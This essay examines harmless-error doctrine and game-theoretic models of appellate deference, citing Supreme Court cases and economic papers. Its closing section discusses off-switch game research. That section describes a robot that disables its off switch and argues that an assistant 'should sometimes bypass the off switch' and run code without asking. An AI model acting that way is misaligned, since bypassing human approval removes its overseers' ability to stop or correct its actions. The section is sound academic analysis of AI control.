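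Chapman and Teale argued that a constitutional error should always lead to a new trial. Justice Black disagreed because he thought some such errors are too small to matter. He held that state courts must apply a federal test to violations of federal rights. Under that test, the prosecution must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the error "did not contribute to the verdict obtained". Black based this burden partly on an old common-law rule that the side that gained from an error had to prove it harmless or lose the judgment. The case against Chapman and Teale was fairly strong, but the Supreme Court reversed their convictions because it thought fair-minded jurors might well have acquitted them without the prosecutor's comments.

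The test is easier for the government to meet when a prisoner has lost all ordinary state appeals and then asks a federal court to examine the conviction, in a proceeding called habeas corpus. In *Brecht v. Abrahamson* (1993), a Supreme Court case, Todd Brecht admitted shooting his brother-in-law but claimed at trial that he had tripped while carrying the rifle. The prosecutor asked why he had never told anyone this before. The prosecutor could properly ask about the hours after the shooting, when Brecht didn't mention tripping to the officer who found his car in a ditch or the man who gave him a lift. But it was improper to ask about his silence after officials had warned him of his right to remain silent, because the warning implied that nobody would use that silence against him.

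Rehnquist held for a five-justice majority that federal judges in such cases should use the *Kotteakos* test, even for constitutional errors. He reasoned that state courts have already applied *Chapman*, and that a retrial years later is costly and unreliable because witnesses forget or disappear. Under *Kotteakos*, the prisoner must show "actual prejudice". Two years later, the Supreme Court softened this requirement in *O'Neal v. McAninch*, holding that a judge in grave doubt must rule for the prisoner. Brecht lost because the improper references took up less than two of the transcript's 900 pages, and the prosecutor could properly have made much the same point from his earlier silence.

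*Brecht* also shows how hard these tests are to apply. The Supreme Court was the sixth court to consider the error, and each earlier court had disagreed with the one before it about whether the error required reversal. Some used different tests, but Wisconsin's highest court and the federal trial judge both applied *Chapman* to the same transcript. The Wisconsin judges emphasised how few the improper remarks were in a four-day trial with 25 witnesses. The federal judge thought the remarks crucial because the defence depended on whether the jury believed Brecht. One case can't show how often judges disagree like this, but a test that requires certainty "beyond a reasonable doubt" evidently does not guarantee agreement.

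| Type of error | Test | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error on appeal, after an objection | Substantial and injurious effect on the verdict | Normally the government |
| Constitutional error on appeal, after an objection | Harmless beyond a reasonable doubt | The government |
| Constitutional error in a state trial, challenged later in federal court | Substantial and injurious effect on the verdict | The prisoner, who still wins if the judge is in grave doubt |
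| Error without an objection | Plain error, which normally requires an effect on the outcome | The defendant |

The Supreme Court held in April 2022 that prisoners in the third row must satisfy a 1996 statute as well as *Brecht*, as Chappell reports in *SCOTUS Adds Extra Obstacle to Federal Habeas Relief for State Prisoners*. For claims that a state court has already rejected on the merits, the statute normally allows federal relief only if the state ruling was contrary to clearly established federal law or applied it unreasonably. A federal judge who is convinced that an error influenced the jury may therefore still have to leave the conviction in place, because a reasonable state judge could have disagreed.

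### A coerced confession

In *Chapman*, Black mentioned three violations that earlier cases had treated as too basic ever to be harmless: using a coerced confession, denying the defendant a lawyer and holding the trial before a biased judge. The Supreme Court removed coerced confessions from that list in *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991).

In 1982 someone shot Oreste Fulminante's 11-year-old stepdaughter and left her body in the Arizona desert. The police suspected him but did not charge him. While later in a federal prison in New York for a gun offence, he made friends with Anthony Sarivola, a former police officer and FBI informant who was posing as a gangster. Other inmates had heard that Fulminante had killed a child and were treating him roughly. Sarivola offered to protect him if he told the truth, and Fulminante confessed. The following year, according to Sarivola's fiancée Donna, he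 confessed to her too. The jury heard both confessions and convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to death.

The nine justices split three ways, and each of the main rulings had a different majority of five:

- The confession to Anthony Sarivola was coerced, because Fulminante faced a credible threat of violence if he did not talk.
- The *Chapman* test applies to coerced confessions, so using one can be harmless.
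- Using this one was not harmless.

Rehnquist wrote the opinion on the second point. He called an error in presenting the case to the jury a "trial error", and reasoned that judges can weigh it against the rest of the evidence. He contrasted it with a "structural" defect in the trial's framework, such as a biased judge. White, who dissented on this point, replied that earlier cases did not divide so neatly. He noted that the error can be harmless when a judge fails to tell the jury about the presumption of innocence, but never when the judge fails to explain reasonable doubt, although both mistakes happen at the same stage. He also thought nobody could know how much weight a jury had given to a confession.

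White's majority opinion on the third point is a good example of how to look for harm. Arizona's highest court had at first found the error harmless because the jury would still have had the "same basic evidence" from Donna Sarivola. White disagreed because the jury's belief in her story could have depended on the first confession. She testified that Fulminante described a brutal murder in detail the first time they met, after she casually asked why he wasn't going home to his family. She said she was disgusted, but she did not tell the authorities and later went on another trip with him. Anthony Sarivola was not much more credible, since the FBI paid him for information and he had once fabricated a tape recording. Jurors could easily have doubted either witness alone, but their matching stories supported each other. The first confession also led to evidence about Anthony Sarivola's ties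 to organised crime, which made Fulminante look like a man who sought out criminals.

An appellate judge therefore can't simply exclude the improper evidence and weigh what is left. In Fulminante's case, the remaining evidence would have been weaker without the error, even though Donna Sarivola's testimony would have been exactly the same.

### Errors that always require reversal

In *Sullivan v. Louisiana* (1993), a jury convicted a man of first-degree murder after the judge gave it a faulty definition of reasonable doubt. He was sentenced to death. Louisiana's highest court found the error harmless beyond a reasonable doubt, but the US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and ruled that this kind of error can never be harmless. To decide whether an error was harmless, a court asks whether it affected the jury's finding of guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Sullivan's jury did not have a proper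 definition of that standard, so the court had no such finding to test.

The Supreme Court's *Neder v. United States* (1999) lists the other errors that the justices had classed as structural by then:

- denying the defendant a lawyer altogether
- holding the trial before a biased judge
- racial discrimination in choosing the grand jury, which decides whether to bring charges
- refusing to let defendants represent themselves
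- closing the trial to the public

Only some of these errors make a wrong verdict more likely. Few defendants would do better without a lawyer, so a judge who wrongly forces a lawyer on a defendant may well improve the chance of an acquittal. Scalia (1999), in *Neder v. United States*, recalled a 1927 case in which Ohio argued that the defendant was clearly guilty and had received only the minimum fine of $100. The justices reversed his conviction anyway because the judge had been biased.

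In *Weaver v. Massachusetts* (2017), Justice Kennedy gave three broad reasons for calling an error structural. Some rights protect an interest other than avoiding wrongful convictions, such as a defendant's freedom to conduct his own defence. The effects of other errors are too hard to measure, as when a judge wrongly stops a defendant from hiring the lawyer he prefers. And some errors, such as denying someone a lawyer altogether, always make a trial unfair.

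During two days of jury selection for Kentel Weaver's murder trial, the courtroom was so full of potential jurors that an officer kept out the public, including Weaver's mother. His lawyer did not object. If the lawyer had objected and raised the closure on appeal, Weaver would generally have been entitled to a new trial without showing any harm. But Weaver first complained years later, by arguing that his lawyer had been incompetent. The Supreme Court held that he then had to show that the lawyer's failure had harmed him, which he could not do. So even an error that "always" requires reversal may not do so if the defendant raises it late and in a different kind of claim.

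### What the jury did, or what the evidence proves

The main dispute about harmless error is whether judges should ask how the error affected the verdict or whether the other evidence proves guilt. The two questions usually have the same answer, but not in the case of Ellis Neder, a lawyer and property developer in Florida.

Neder used shell companies and inflated appraisals to borrow far more than he had paid for his land. He kept more than $7 million and left nearly all of it off his tax returns. The tax crime that prosecutors charged requires a "material" falsehood, meaning one that could influence the tax authorities. Following the law at the time, the trial judge decided himself whether Neder's false statements were material and told the jurors they did not need to consider it. Neder objected. While his appeal was pending, the Supreme Court ruled in another case that the jury must decide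 whether a falsehood is material.

Rehnquist, joined by O'Connor and three other justices, found the error harmless. He asked whether any reasonable doubt remained that "a rational jury" would have convicted Neder without the error. Leaving more than $5 million off a tax return obviously affects the tax owed, and Neder had never argued otherwise. He had argued that the loans were not income because he intended to repay them, and that his accountant and lawyer had advised him not to report them. A retrial would have been about those arguments, which the first jury had already rejected under correct instructions.

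In *Kotteakos*, by contrast, Rutledge asked how the error had affected the actual jurors. Neder's jurors had made no finding on materiality, so Rehnquist had to decide what a hypothetical jury would have found.

Scalia, joined by Souter and Ginsburg, accepted that Neder was plainly guilty but thought this irrelevant. He objected that the trial judge had decided a question that belonged to the jury, and that the appellate judges were now remedying the error by deciding it themselves. A judge may never order a jury to convict, however strong the evidence, so Scalia asked how many elements a judge could take away from the jury before the error became structural. He would have called the error harmless only if the jury could not have found what it did without also finding the missing element.

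Scalia would let appellate judges speculate to confirm a verdict that a jury had given, but not to supply one that it had not. He explained the difference with an analogy. If he orders for his wife in a restaurant, the decision isn't hers, even if he is certain what she would have chosen. But if she has already ordered, and the waiter reports a change in the side dish while she is away from the table, he can tell the waiter to keep her order. It is still her order, even if he is wrong about whether she would have changed it.

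Rehnquist replied that, under his rule, the error is not harmless if the defendant disputed the missing element and offered evidence that could support a finding in his favour. The appellate judges only check whether such evidence exists, so they do not become a second jury. Justice Stevens, who agreed with the result in *Neder v. United States* but not all the reasoning, asked why Scalia would reverse only when the defendant had objected in time if the error was as grave as Scalia described. Scalia answered that people can lose even fundamental rights by failing to claim them.

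Rehnquist has the better argument if the aim is to avoid wrongful convictions, since there was almost no chance that a jury would have found $5 million immaterial. But Scalia objected that judges had no authority to decide that question for the jury, and predicting the jury's answer accurately doesn't give them that authority. He compared it to ordering for his wife, who he doubted would let him do so regularly even if he rarely chose wrong.

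The answers to the two questions can also differ in the opposite direction. Suppose a jury convicts on thin but sufficient evidence, after the judge wrongly admitted a map that nobody mentioned again. The map did not influence the verdict, so the conviction stands under *Kotteakos*. A judge who asks whether the other evidence proves guilt might decide that it doesn't, and reverse the conviction.

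### Judging guilt from a transcript

To decide whether the other evidence proves guilt, a reviewer often has to decide which witnesses to believe. In *Anderson*, the Supreme Court would not let appellate judges choose between two readings of one remark by Auddie Boone, because they had not heard her tone of voice. Judges who call the evidence against a defendant "overwhelming" may be making the same kind of choice about every witness in the case. They have less to guide them than the judges in *Anderson* had, because a jury does not give reasons, so they can't tell whether it believed the eyewitness, the confession or both.

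This hardly mattered in *Neder*, because whether $5 million was a material sum did not depend on anyone's honesty. It mattered a great deal in *Fulminante*, where two courts that had not seen Donna Sarivola testify disagreed about her evidence. Arizona's highest court called it "overwhelming", while five US justices thought a jury might not have believed her without the other confession.

The transcript may also lack evidence that would have come out in a correct trial. If a judge rules that an issue does not matter, the defence has little reason to call witnesses about it. Rehnquist dealt with this by noting that Neder did not claim to have any further evidence on materiality. Other defendants may struggle to show, years later, what a witness would have said.

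Judges can reasonably defend looking at the strength of the other evidence, however, because they can't read jurors' minds and that evidence is often the best clue to whether an error mattered. Rutledge himself wrote that an error might be harmless in a one-sided case and decisive in a close one. He objected to judges who use the evidence to reach their own verdict rather than to work out what influenced the jury. He recognised that this distinction is "easy to ignore when the sense of guilt comes strongly from the record".

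Many critics think judges ignore Rutledge's question. Black complained in *Chapman* that California's courts perhaps paid too much attention to "overwhelming evidence". Harry Edwards, a federal appeals judge, argued in *To Err Is Human, But Not Always Harmless* (1995) that judges too readily excuse an error once the record has convinced them of guilt, and urged them to return to asking how the error affected the verdict. Wetmore's *Harmless Errors Are Harming Our Courts' Integrity* describes a long shift towards judging guilt, and notes that courts had ruled errors harmless in the appeals of some prisoners whom DNA tests later cleared. Returning to Rutledge's question would help only if judges can estimate how an error affects jurors, which researchers have to test by experiment.

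### Which harms should count

Roger Traynor, a chief justice of California, wrote the classic book on the subject, *The Riddle of Harmless Error* (1970). He thought automatic reversal encourages lawyers to abuse the courts and the public to ridicule them, but he warned appellate judges not to become a second jury. He argued that a conviction should stand only if it is "highly probable" that the error did not affect the judgment, a less demanding standard than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. He also wanted the federal harmless-error statute to govern constitutional errors.

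Greabe revives this test and gives it a theoretical basis. He treats harmless error as a question of remedy. By the time of an appeal the unfair trial is over, so overturning the conviction is a substitute for the fair trial the defendant should have had, as money is a substitute for an unbroken arm. In his view the Constitution does not generally require courts to provide substitutes, so they may weigh the drawbacks of overturning a conviction. The exception is a conviction under a law that is unconstitutional, either in itself or as applied to the defendant, because that wrong continues as long as the conviction stands.

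Greabe would therefore replace the *Chapman* and *Brecht* tests, and the division between trial and structural errors, with Traynor's single test. As an exception, he would let judges set aside a conviction to protect fundamental values, even if the error almost certainly did not affect the verdict. His examples include biased judges, racial discrimination and deliberate misconduct by officials. A guilty defendant who wins on such a ground serves the public by making officials obey the rules.

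In *Harmless Errors and Substantial Rights* (2018), the law professor Daniel Epps argued that harmlessness is part of the definition of each right, not a question about remedies. For example, the Constitution gives defendants a right to confront the witnesses against them. On the usual view, a judge violates this right by admitting an accusation made to the police by someone who never came to court to face questions. Epps sees it as a right not to be *convicted* on the basis of such an accusation. On his view, if the accusation did not contribute to the verdict, admitting it did not violate the right, so there is nothing to remedy.

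This view explains why the US Supreme Court, which has the power to say what federal rights mean, can make state courts follow *Chapman*. It also explains why an appellate court can't uphold the conviction of an obviously guilty person who never had a jury, because convicting someone without a jury's verdict violates the right to one. Epps thinks it would also make judges more honest, because they could no longer announce a broad right and then quietly shrink it by calling violations harmless.

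Greabe raised three objections, which Epps, in *The Right Approach to Harmless Error*, tried to answer:

- **Trials.** If harmless evidence violates no right, Greabe asked, why must a trial judge exclude it? Epps replied that the judge can't know in the middle of a trial what will turn out to be harmless.
- **Later federal challenges.** The tests in *Chapman* and *Brecht* differ, so the same right would seem to have two definitions. Epps replied that the right stays the same and only the test for enforcing it changes. (Both men think *Brecht* was wrong anyway.)
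- **Congress.** Greabe worried that Congress would find it harder to let wrongly convicted people sue over violations at their trials. Epps replied that they could still sue over errors that contributed to their convictions, and he saw little reason to pay damages for the rest.

The first reply works in practice, but it has the odd consequence that a trial judge who knowingly admits forbidden evidence violates no one's rights unless and until the jury convicts. Epps says this may be the toughest objection to his theory. Greabe's approach avoids the problem, but he has to protect the right to a fair jury by listing it among fundamental values, while for Epps the protection follows from the right itself.

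In *A Contextual Approach to Harmless Error Review* (2017), Justin Murray, another law professor, argues that judges should ask which interests the violated rule protects and whether the error damaged them. An effect on the verdict is only one kind of damage. Courts exclude coerced confessions partly because they may be false, but White pointed out in *Fulminante* that the ban also covers true ones, because the police should not force people to convict themselves. Strong evidence of guilt may show that a coerced confession did not mislead the jury, but it does not undo the harm of forcing the defendant to confess.

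Murray's approach applies some of Kennedy's reasoning about structural errors in *Weaver* to ordinary errors. Its weakness is that judges would have to agree on what each rule is for and how much each purpose matters. Two panels could easily treat the same error differently, whereas the list of structural errors is crude but fairly predictable. Anyone writing a harmless-error rule for an AI system's mistakes would face the same trade-off.

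All these approaches would probably give Hale a new trial, because he disputed the element that the judge left out. Suppose instead that Hale had denied being the robber, but nobody disputed that the robber threatened the teller. Traynor's and Rehnquist's tests would then uphold the conviction. Scalia would order a new trial unless the jury's other findings necessarily included a threat. Under Murray's approach, the judges would have to decide how much it matters that citizens, rather than officials, decide every element of a crime, even an undisputed one.

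## Models of when deference reduces mistakes

Judges defend deference mainly from experience, and the dispute over harmless error is largely about which mistakes deserve a remedy. Neither the judges' experience nor that dispute settles whether appeals reduce the number of mistakes. Economists and political scientists have studied this question with mathematical models, in which they specify what each court knows and wants and then work out its best course. The models can show what has to be true for deference to reduce mistakes, but not how real courts behave.

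### Letting the loser decide whether to appeal

Losing parties often know things the judges don't. For example, a driver who testified that the light was green knows whether it was. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, the law and economics scholar Shavell (1995) used this private knowledge to argue for allowing appeals. If an appeal costs the right amount, it will be worth bringing mostly for people the trial court wronged.

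Suppose, with invented numbers, that $100,000 is at stake, and that appellate judges reverse 80 per cent of wrong decisions and 10 per cent of right ones. An appeal is then worth $80,000 on average to a loser who was wronged and $10,000 to one who wasn't. If appealing costs more than $10,000 but less than $80,000, only losers who were wronged will appeal. The state can bring the cost into that range by adding a fee if lawyers charge less than $10,000, or by paying a subsidy if they charge more than $80,000.

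This sorting matters because even fairly accurate reviewers can add more mistakes than they correct when most of the decisions they review are right. Suppose trial courts decide 1,000 cases and get 100 wrong. If appellate judges reviewed them all, they would correct 80 mistakes but overturn 90 correct decisions, leaving 110 wrong results instead of 100. If only the 100 wronged parties appealed, the judges would still correct 80 mistakes, but they would create none and hear a tenth as many cases.

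Shavell used this reasoning to explain why losing parties, rather than the higher court, start appeals. It also explains why running an appeals process may be cheaper than improving trials, since better trials cost more in every case. Shavell (2010) later expressed the point as a threshold, under which a case isn't worth reviewing if the probability of reversal times its benefit is less than the cost of review.

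However, the right cost depends on the stake. With $1 million at stake, an appeal is worth $100,000 to a loser who was not wronged, so a cost that deters only the unwronged losers in smaller cases deters nobody in larger ones. Cost would also do little to sort prisoners who face twenty years and have free lawyers, since they have strong reason to appeal whether or not the verdict was right.

Edward Schwartz argued in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1995) that if only wronged parties appeal, the appeal itself proves that the trial court was wrong, so a rational judge would reverse every time without reviewing the case. But once losers know that every appeal succeeds, they all appeal, and the appeal no longer proves anything. Schwartz criticized Shavell for treating judges as automatons who never notice this. He also objected that Shavell let losers choose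 whether to appeal but took the cases that reach trial as fixed. More accurate trials would presumably discourage some people with bad claims from suing, so Shavell had overestimated what appeals add.

Shavell had noticed the difficulty about judges and suggested that procedural rules should forbid them to consider the fact that someone had appealed. Schwartz answered that this was not "subgame perfect", a game theory term for a plan that everyone would still want to follow when the time came. In his *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* (1996), Shavell wrote that both criticisms were essentially about this assumption, and he did not find them problematic.

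The assumption is less strange in law than in game theory, because courts often tell people to ignore informative facts. Jurors may not hold a defendant's silence against him, which is why Ruth Chapman won her appeal. Appellate judges also have to identify an error in the record, so they can't reverse a decision just because somebody appealed it. But as Daughety and Reinganum (2000) point out in *Appealing judgments*, Shavell acknowledged that no doctrine seemed to forbid judges from drawing inferences from the fact of an appeal.

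In Daughety and Reinganum's model, appellate judges treat the decision to appeal as one clue among several to how the Supreme Court would read the law. If budget cuts make the judges rely more on this clue, it can become less informative, because appellants take the judges' reasoning into account when they decide whether to appeal. The model covers only appeals about the interpretation of law, not about evidence or procedure.

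In practice, the parties who appeal don't seem to be limited to those who were wronged. Federal appeals courts reversed in only 8.5 per cent of the cases they decided on the merits in 2016, according to Shahshahani's *The Fact-Law Distinction*. The figure would presumably be much higher if nearly everyone who appealed had been wronged, although deference and the harmless-error rule also keep it down.

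### The threat of an appeal

Appeals can also prevent mistakes. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) models a decision-maker who wants to favour one side. Suppose the correct award is $100,000, the decision-maker would prefer $150,000, and an appeal costs each side $15,000. The side paying the award would appeal anything above $115,000, so the decision-maker awards $115,000 and nobody appeals. Random checks can have a similar effect, but only if somebody carries them out.

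The threat of appeal restrains only decisions that someone has a reason and a right to appeal. Shavell's example is Social Security, where an applicant can contest a benefit that is too small but nobody contests one that is too large. Criminal trials have the same gap, because the prosecution can't appeal an acquittal.

It can even distort the decisions of a judge who favours neither party. The political scientist Hübert models this in *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (2019), where one party can afford a better appeal than the other. A judge who minds being reversed more than she values a correct result will lean towards the stronger party in close cases, because that party is more likely to expose a mistake. In one of Hübert's numerical examples, she has to be about 56 per cent sure that the weaker party is right before she rules for him. A judge who minds reversal less leans towards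 the weaker party, and works less hard on the case than she would if nobody could appeal, because she counts on the loser to find her mistakes.

### How far to trust what only the trial court saw

Appellate judges have to decide how much to trust a trial court that knows more than they do. In *A Theory of Judicial Deference*, Baker and Kornhauser (2015) divide the facts into global facts, which both courts can see, and local facts, which only the trial court can see. In a contract dispute, the text of the contract is a global fact, while the witnesses' manner is a local one.

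A case in their model is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1. The first, x, measures how strongly the global facts favour holding the defendant liable, and the second, y, does the same for the local facts. Every combination is equally likely. The appellate court thinks the defendant should be liable if x + y is at least 1, but it can see only x.

With probability m, the trial court is trustworthy and decides every case as the appellate court would if the appellate court could see both numbers. Otherwise the trial court is biased, meaning it gives x too little weight. A number c, also between 0 and 1, measures how close the biased court's view is to the appellate court's. At c = 1 the two courts agree completely, and at c = 0 the biased court ignores the text and finds liability whenever y is above one half.

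Take a case in which the text points against liability, so that x is below one half. The appellate judges have two options:

- **Decide on the text alone.** They rule that the defendant is not liable. This is wrong if y is greater than 1 − x, which happens with probability x.
- **Affirm whatever the trial court decided.** This is never wrong if the trial court is trustworthy. A biased court, however, finds liability once y reaches (1 + c)/2 − cx, when it should wait until y reaches 1 − x. The gap between those two points is (1 − c)(½ − x). Multiplying by the chance of bias gives a probability of error of k(½ − x), where k = (1 − m)(1 − c).

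Deciding on the text alone is therefore safer only when x is less than k(½ − x), or equivalently, less than k/(2(1 + k)). By symmetry, the upper cut-off is 1 minus that value. Between the two cut-offs, the judges should affirm.

Suppose the trial court has an even chance of being biased, and a biased court ignores the text completely. Then m = 0.5, c = 0 and k = 0.5, so the cut-offs are 1/6 and 5/6. As x goes from 0 to one half, the probability of a mistake rises from 0 to 1/6 at the cut-off and then falls back to 0. On a graph this forms a triangle with an area of 1/24, and the cases with x above one half add another 1/24. The appellate court therefore reaches the wrong result in 1/12 of cases, or 8.3 per cent. It would be wrong in 12.5 per cent of cases if it always affirmed, and in 25 per cent if it always decided on the text alone.

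The same formulas give the results for other levels of trust, still with c = 0:

| Chance that the trial court is trustworthy | Affirm if x is between | Mistakes under this rule | Mistakes if it always affirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 and 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 0.05 and 0.95 | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 0.17 and 0.83 | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| 0% | 0.25 and 0.75 | 12.5% | 25% |

Most surprisingly, the last row shows that appellate judges should affirm whenever x is between 1/4 and 3/4, even if they are certain that the trial court is biased and ignores the text. This is because when the text is unclear, the right answer depends mostly on the witnesses, and the biased court has at least paid attention to them. The row for 90 per cent shows that overruling achieves little when the trial court is usually trustworthy.

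The model also shows why a reviewer might let a doubtful decision stand. In the even-chance example, suppose x is 0.2, so that, judging by the text alone, there is a 20 per cent chance that the defendant should be liable. A trustworthy court finds liability in 20 per cent of such cases and a biased one in 50 per cent, so the trial court's finding of liability is evidence that raises the chance to 57 per cent. If x is 0.1, the same calculation gives 33 per cent, and the judges should overrule.

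In Baker and Kornhauser's model, the reviewer thus overrules a decision whenever it is more likely wrong than right. Under the clear-error standard, a court needs stronger grounds to overrule, and accuracy alone doesn't justify that extra deference in the model. The reason for it would have to be something the model leaves out, such as the burden of more appeals, the value of ending disputes, or appellate judges' overconfidence in their own reading of the record.

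A small change to the model covers questions of law. If the appellate court gives x more weight than y, the range in which it should affirm shrinks. When x gets three times the weight of y and the chance of a biased court is still one half, the range narrows from 0.17–0.83 to 0.39–0.61. If only x matters, the range disappears and the judges should decide every case for themselves. On this view, a question of law is one that the appellate court can answer without local facts. This fits *Salve Regina* better than *Anderson*, which requires deference even to findings based on documents.

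Baker and Kornhauser then let the appellate court learn from experience, although they solve this version only for c = 0. When x is one half, trustworthy and biased courts are equally likely to find liability, so the appellate court can't learn from the decision which kind of court made it. When x is 1/4, a trustworthy court finds liability a quarter of the time and a biased one half the time. If the two kinds were equally likely beforehand, a finding of liability lowers the chance that the court is trustworthy to one third, while the opposite finding raises it to 60 per cent. The appellate court learns the most from cases near the cut-offs, and it learns from a decision only if it left the trial court free to choose. A biased court that cares enough about keeping its freedom will decide some early cases against its own preferences. But it won't imitate a trustworthy court perfectly, because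 the appellate court would then learn nothing from its decisions, and the biased court would gain nothing by restraining itself.

The model omits a good deal:

- The trial court never misreads the local facts, so its only fault is bias.
- The appellate judges never misread the global facts.
- Reviewing a case costs nothing.
- A mistake in one direction is as bad as a mistake in the other, which few people believe about convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty.

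No one has measured m or c for a real court, so the model can fit almost any pattern of deference. Baker and Kornhauser used it to explain why courts deferred to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The model could equally explain *Loper Bright*, which ended the practice, if judges had come to trust agencies less or to value their expertise less.

### A trial court that shades the facts

In Baker and Kornhauser's model, the trial court announces only a result. Real trial judges also announce findings of fact, which appellate judges must accept unless they are clearly wrong. In Shahshahani's model, a trial court can use those findings to avoid applying a legal rule it dislikes.

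In his example, the appellate court wants a speed limit of 50 miles an hour and the trial court wants 60. The driver was doing 52. The trial court can't raise the limit, but it can acquit the driver by finding that he was doing 48. The appellate court can't reject that finding, because the record is too vague to show that it is clearly wrong. The appellate court could still convict the driver by lowering the limit to just under 48, but then every later driver would have to obey a limit that neither court wants.

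Some departures from the record are honest. If a police report suggests a speed of 51 but the witnesses convince the trial judge that the true speed was 49, a finding of 49 helps both courts. But the appellate judges can't tell this finding from a dishonest one.

Shahshahani proves that unless the two courts' views are identical, the trial court will not always report the facts truthfully. If it always did, the appellate judges would have no reason to move the limit from 50. But if they never moved it, the trial court could safely distort the facts whenever it wanted a different result.

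An example with invented numbers shows how much error the appellate court may have to tolerate. Suppose the speed in the record is 52, but the true speed could be anything from 47 to 57 with equal probability, and the appellate judges consider one wrong result as bad as setting the limit 5 miles an hour off. The trial court reports 47. The appellate judges know that a court with these views would report 47 whatever the driver's true speed, so they learn nothing from the report, and there is still a 70 per cent chance that he was speeding. They affirm the acquittal anyway, because convicting him would mean lowering the limit to 47, which they consider worse than accepting the higher chance of a wrong result. Without deference, they would have used the record's figure of 52 and been right 70 per cent of the time instead of 30.

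If the record gives the speed as 54, the trial court can report nothing lower than 49. The appellate judges would lower the limit by one mile an hour to convict a driver who was probably speeding, because the change is so small. The trial court foresees this, so it doesn't shade the facts. With these numbers, the threat of a lower limit deters shading whenever the record's figure is above 52.5. In one version of Shahshahani's model, the appellate judges never have to carry out the threat, so an observer would see them always apply the same rule and would miss the threat that makes this possible. In another version, both courts sometimes gamble, and reversals occur.

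Deference always benefits the trial court, which can ignore the extra freedom when it doesn't need it. The appellate court benefits only if the gap between the two courts' preferred rules is below some threshold, which is less than the record's margin of error. In the example, the record is accurate to within 5 miles an hour and the courts' preferred rules differ by 10, so deference harms the appellate court.

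This casts doubt on the idea that appellate courts defer out of self-interest, to get better fact-finding from trial judges. If they did, they would defer more to trial judges who shared their views, and Shahshahani sees no such pattern. He suggests that a higher court or the legislature imposes deference on them. For example, the Federal Circuit, which hears all patent appeals, for years reviewed trial judges' findings about the meaning of technical terms without deference. The Supreme Court ended this practice in 2015, in *Teva Pharmaceuticals v. Sandoz*.

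Police testimony is Shahshahani's most troubling example. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled in *Mapp v. Ohio* that state prosecutors could not use evidence from illegal searches. Soon afterwards, police officers who had previously testified to searching suspects for little or no reason began testifying that the suspects had panicked and dropped the evidence. Lawyers called this "dropsy" testimony. Shahshahani thinks some trial judges who disliked the new rule may have accepted stories they didn't believe, though he recognises that nobody can verify this directly. Critics usually assume instead that such testimony deceives judges.

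Baker and Kornhauser use a similar story to illustrate sensible deference. In *People v. Moore*, officers testified that the defendant had dropped something into a bush where they later found a pistol. He argued that nobody would be foolish enough to do that in front of the police. The appellate court upheld his conviction, calling such behaviour "not only believable, but common". In Baker and Kornhauser's terms, the global facts were inconclusive, so the appellate judges were right to rely on a trial court that had seen the officers testify. But an inconclusive record also gives a trial judge the most room to shade the facts, on Shahshahani's account.

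His model assumes that the trial judge already knows the truth and that the appellate judges know exactly which rule the trial judge would prefer. It therefore leaves out honest mistakes about a witness and the work of finding out what happened.

### A machine with an off switch

In all these models, the first decision-maker can't refuse to be reviewed. *The Off-Switch Game*, a computer science paper by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), describes a robot that can. The robot's goal is to benefit a person, but it is unsure what the person wants. It can act at once, which bypasses the person's control; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

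Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because the person will allow the action if it is good and block it if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the action might be either good or bad.

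The result weakens if the person makes mistakes. In the invented example, a person who chooses wrongly a quarter of the time reduces the value of waiting from 6 to 3.5, which is still better than acting. But if the action is 95 per cent likely to be good, acting is worth 9, and waiting is better only if the person is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. With equal stakes on both sides and a constant error rate, the robot should wait only for someone who is wrong less often than its own best guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume, more realistically, that people make fewer errors when more is at stake, and find a similar trade-off. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the toddler an off switch.

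A designer can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), *The Off-Switch Game* implies a fine balance, because a very uncertain robot would always wait and be too inefficient to be useful. But some uncertainty is essential. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot with no uncertainty will disable its switch if the person is imperfectly rational.

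The game also assumes that the person knows what the action is worth. In Baker and Kornhauser's terms, the person sees both x and y. In an appeal, by contrast, the reviewer knows less about the facts. The assumption is also doubtful for an advanced AI system, which may have read and computed far more than the person supervising it.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, an AI assistant has some code that will delete a person's unwanted files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is the old or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

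| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing from the question. The code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so the person refuses, and 2 on version 2.0, so the person agrees. The overall average is 1. The best policy is to run old code without asking and to ask only about modern code. The person still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, but the average rises to 1.75. The assistant should therefore sometimes bypass the off switch, even when the person is perfectly rational and has identical goals.

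Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can safely make every decision. A trial judge has seen the whole record and the witnesses, so if only information mattered, appellate judges would have no reason to review anything. The case for appeals depends on the possibility that the trial judge is biased, slants the facts, or reasons badly. Likewise, if an AI system knows everything its supervisor knows and more, the case for letting the supervisor overrule it depends on doubts about its goals or its reasoning.

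If the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, the person can safely make every decision. Justice Blackmun made a similar argument about written reasons in *Salve Regina*, but the transcript in *Anderson* could not convey everything the trial judge had observed.

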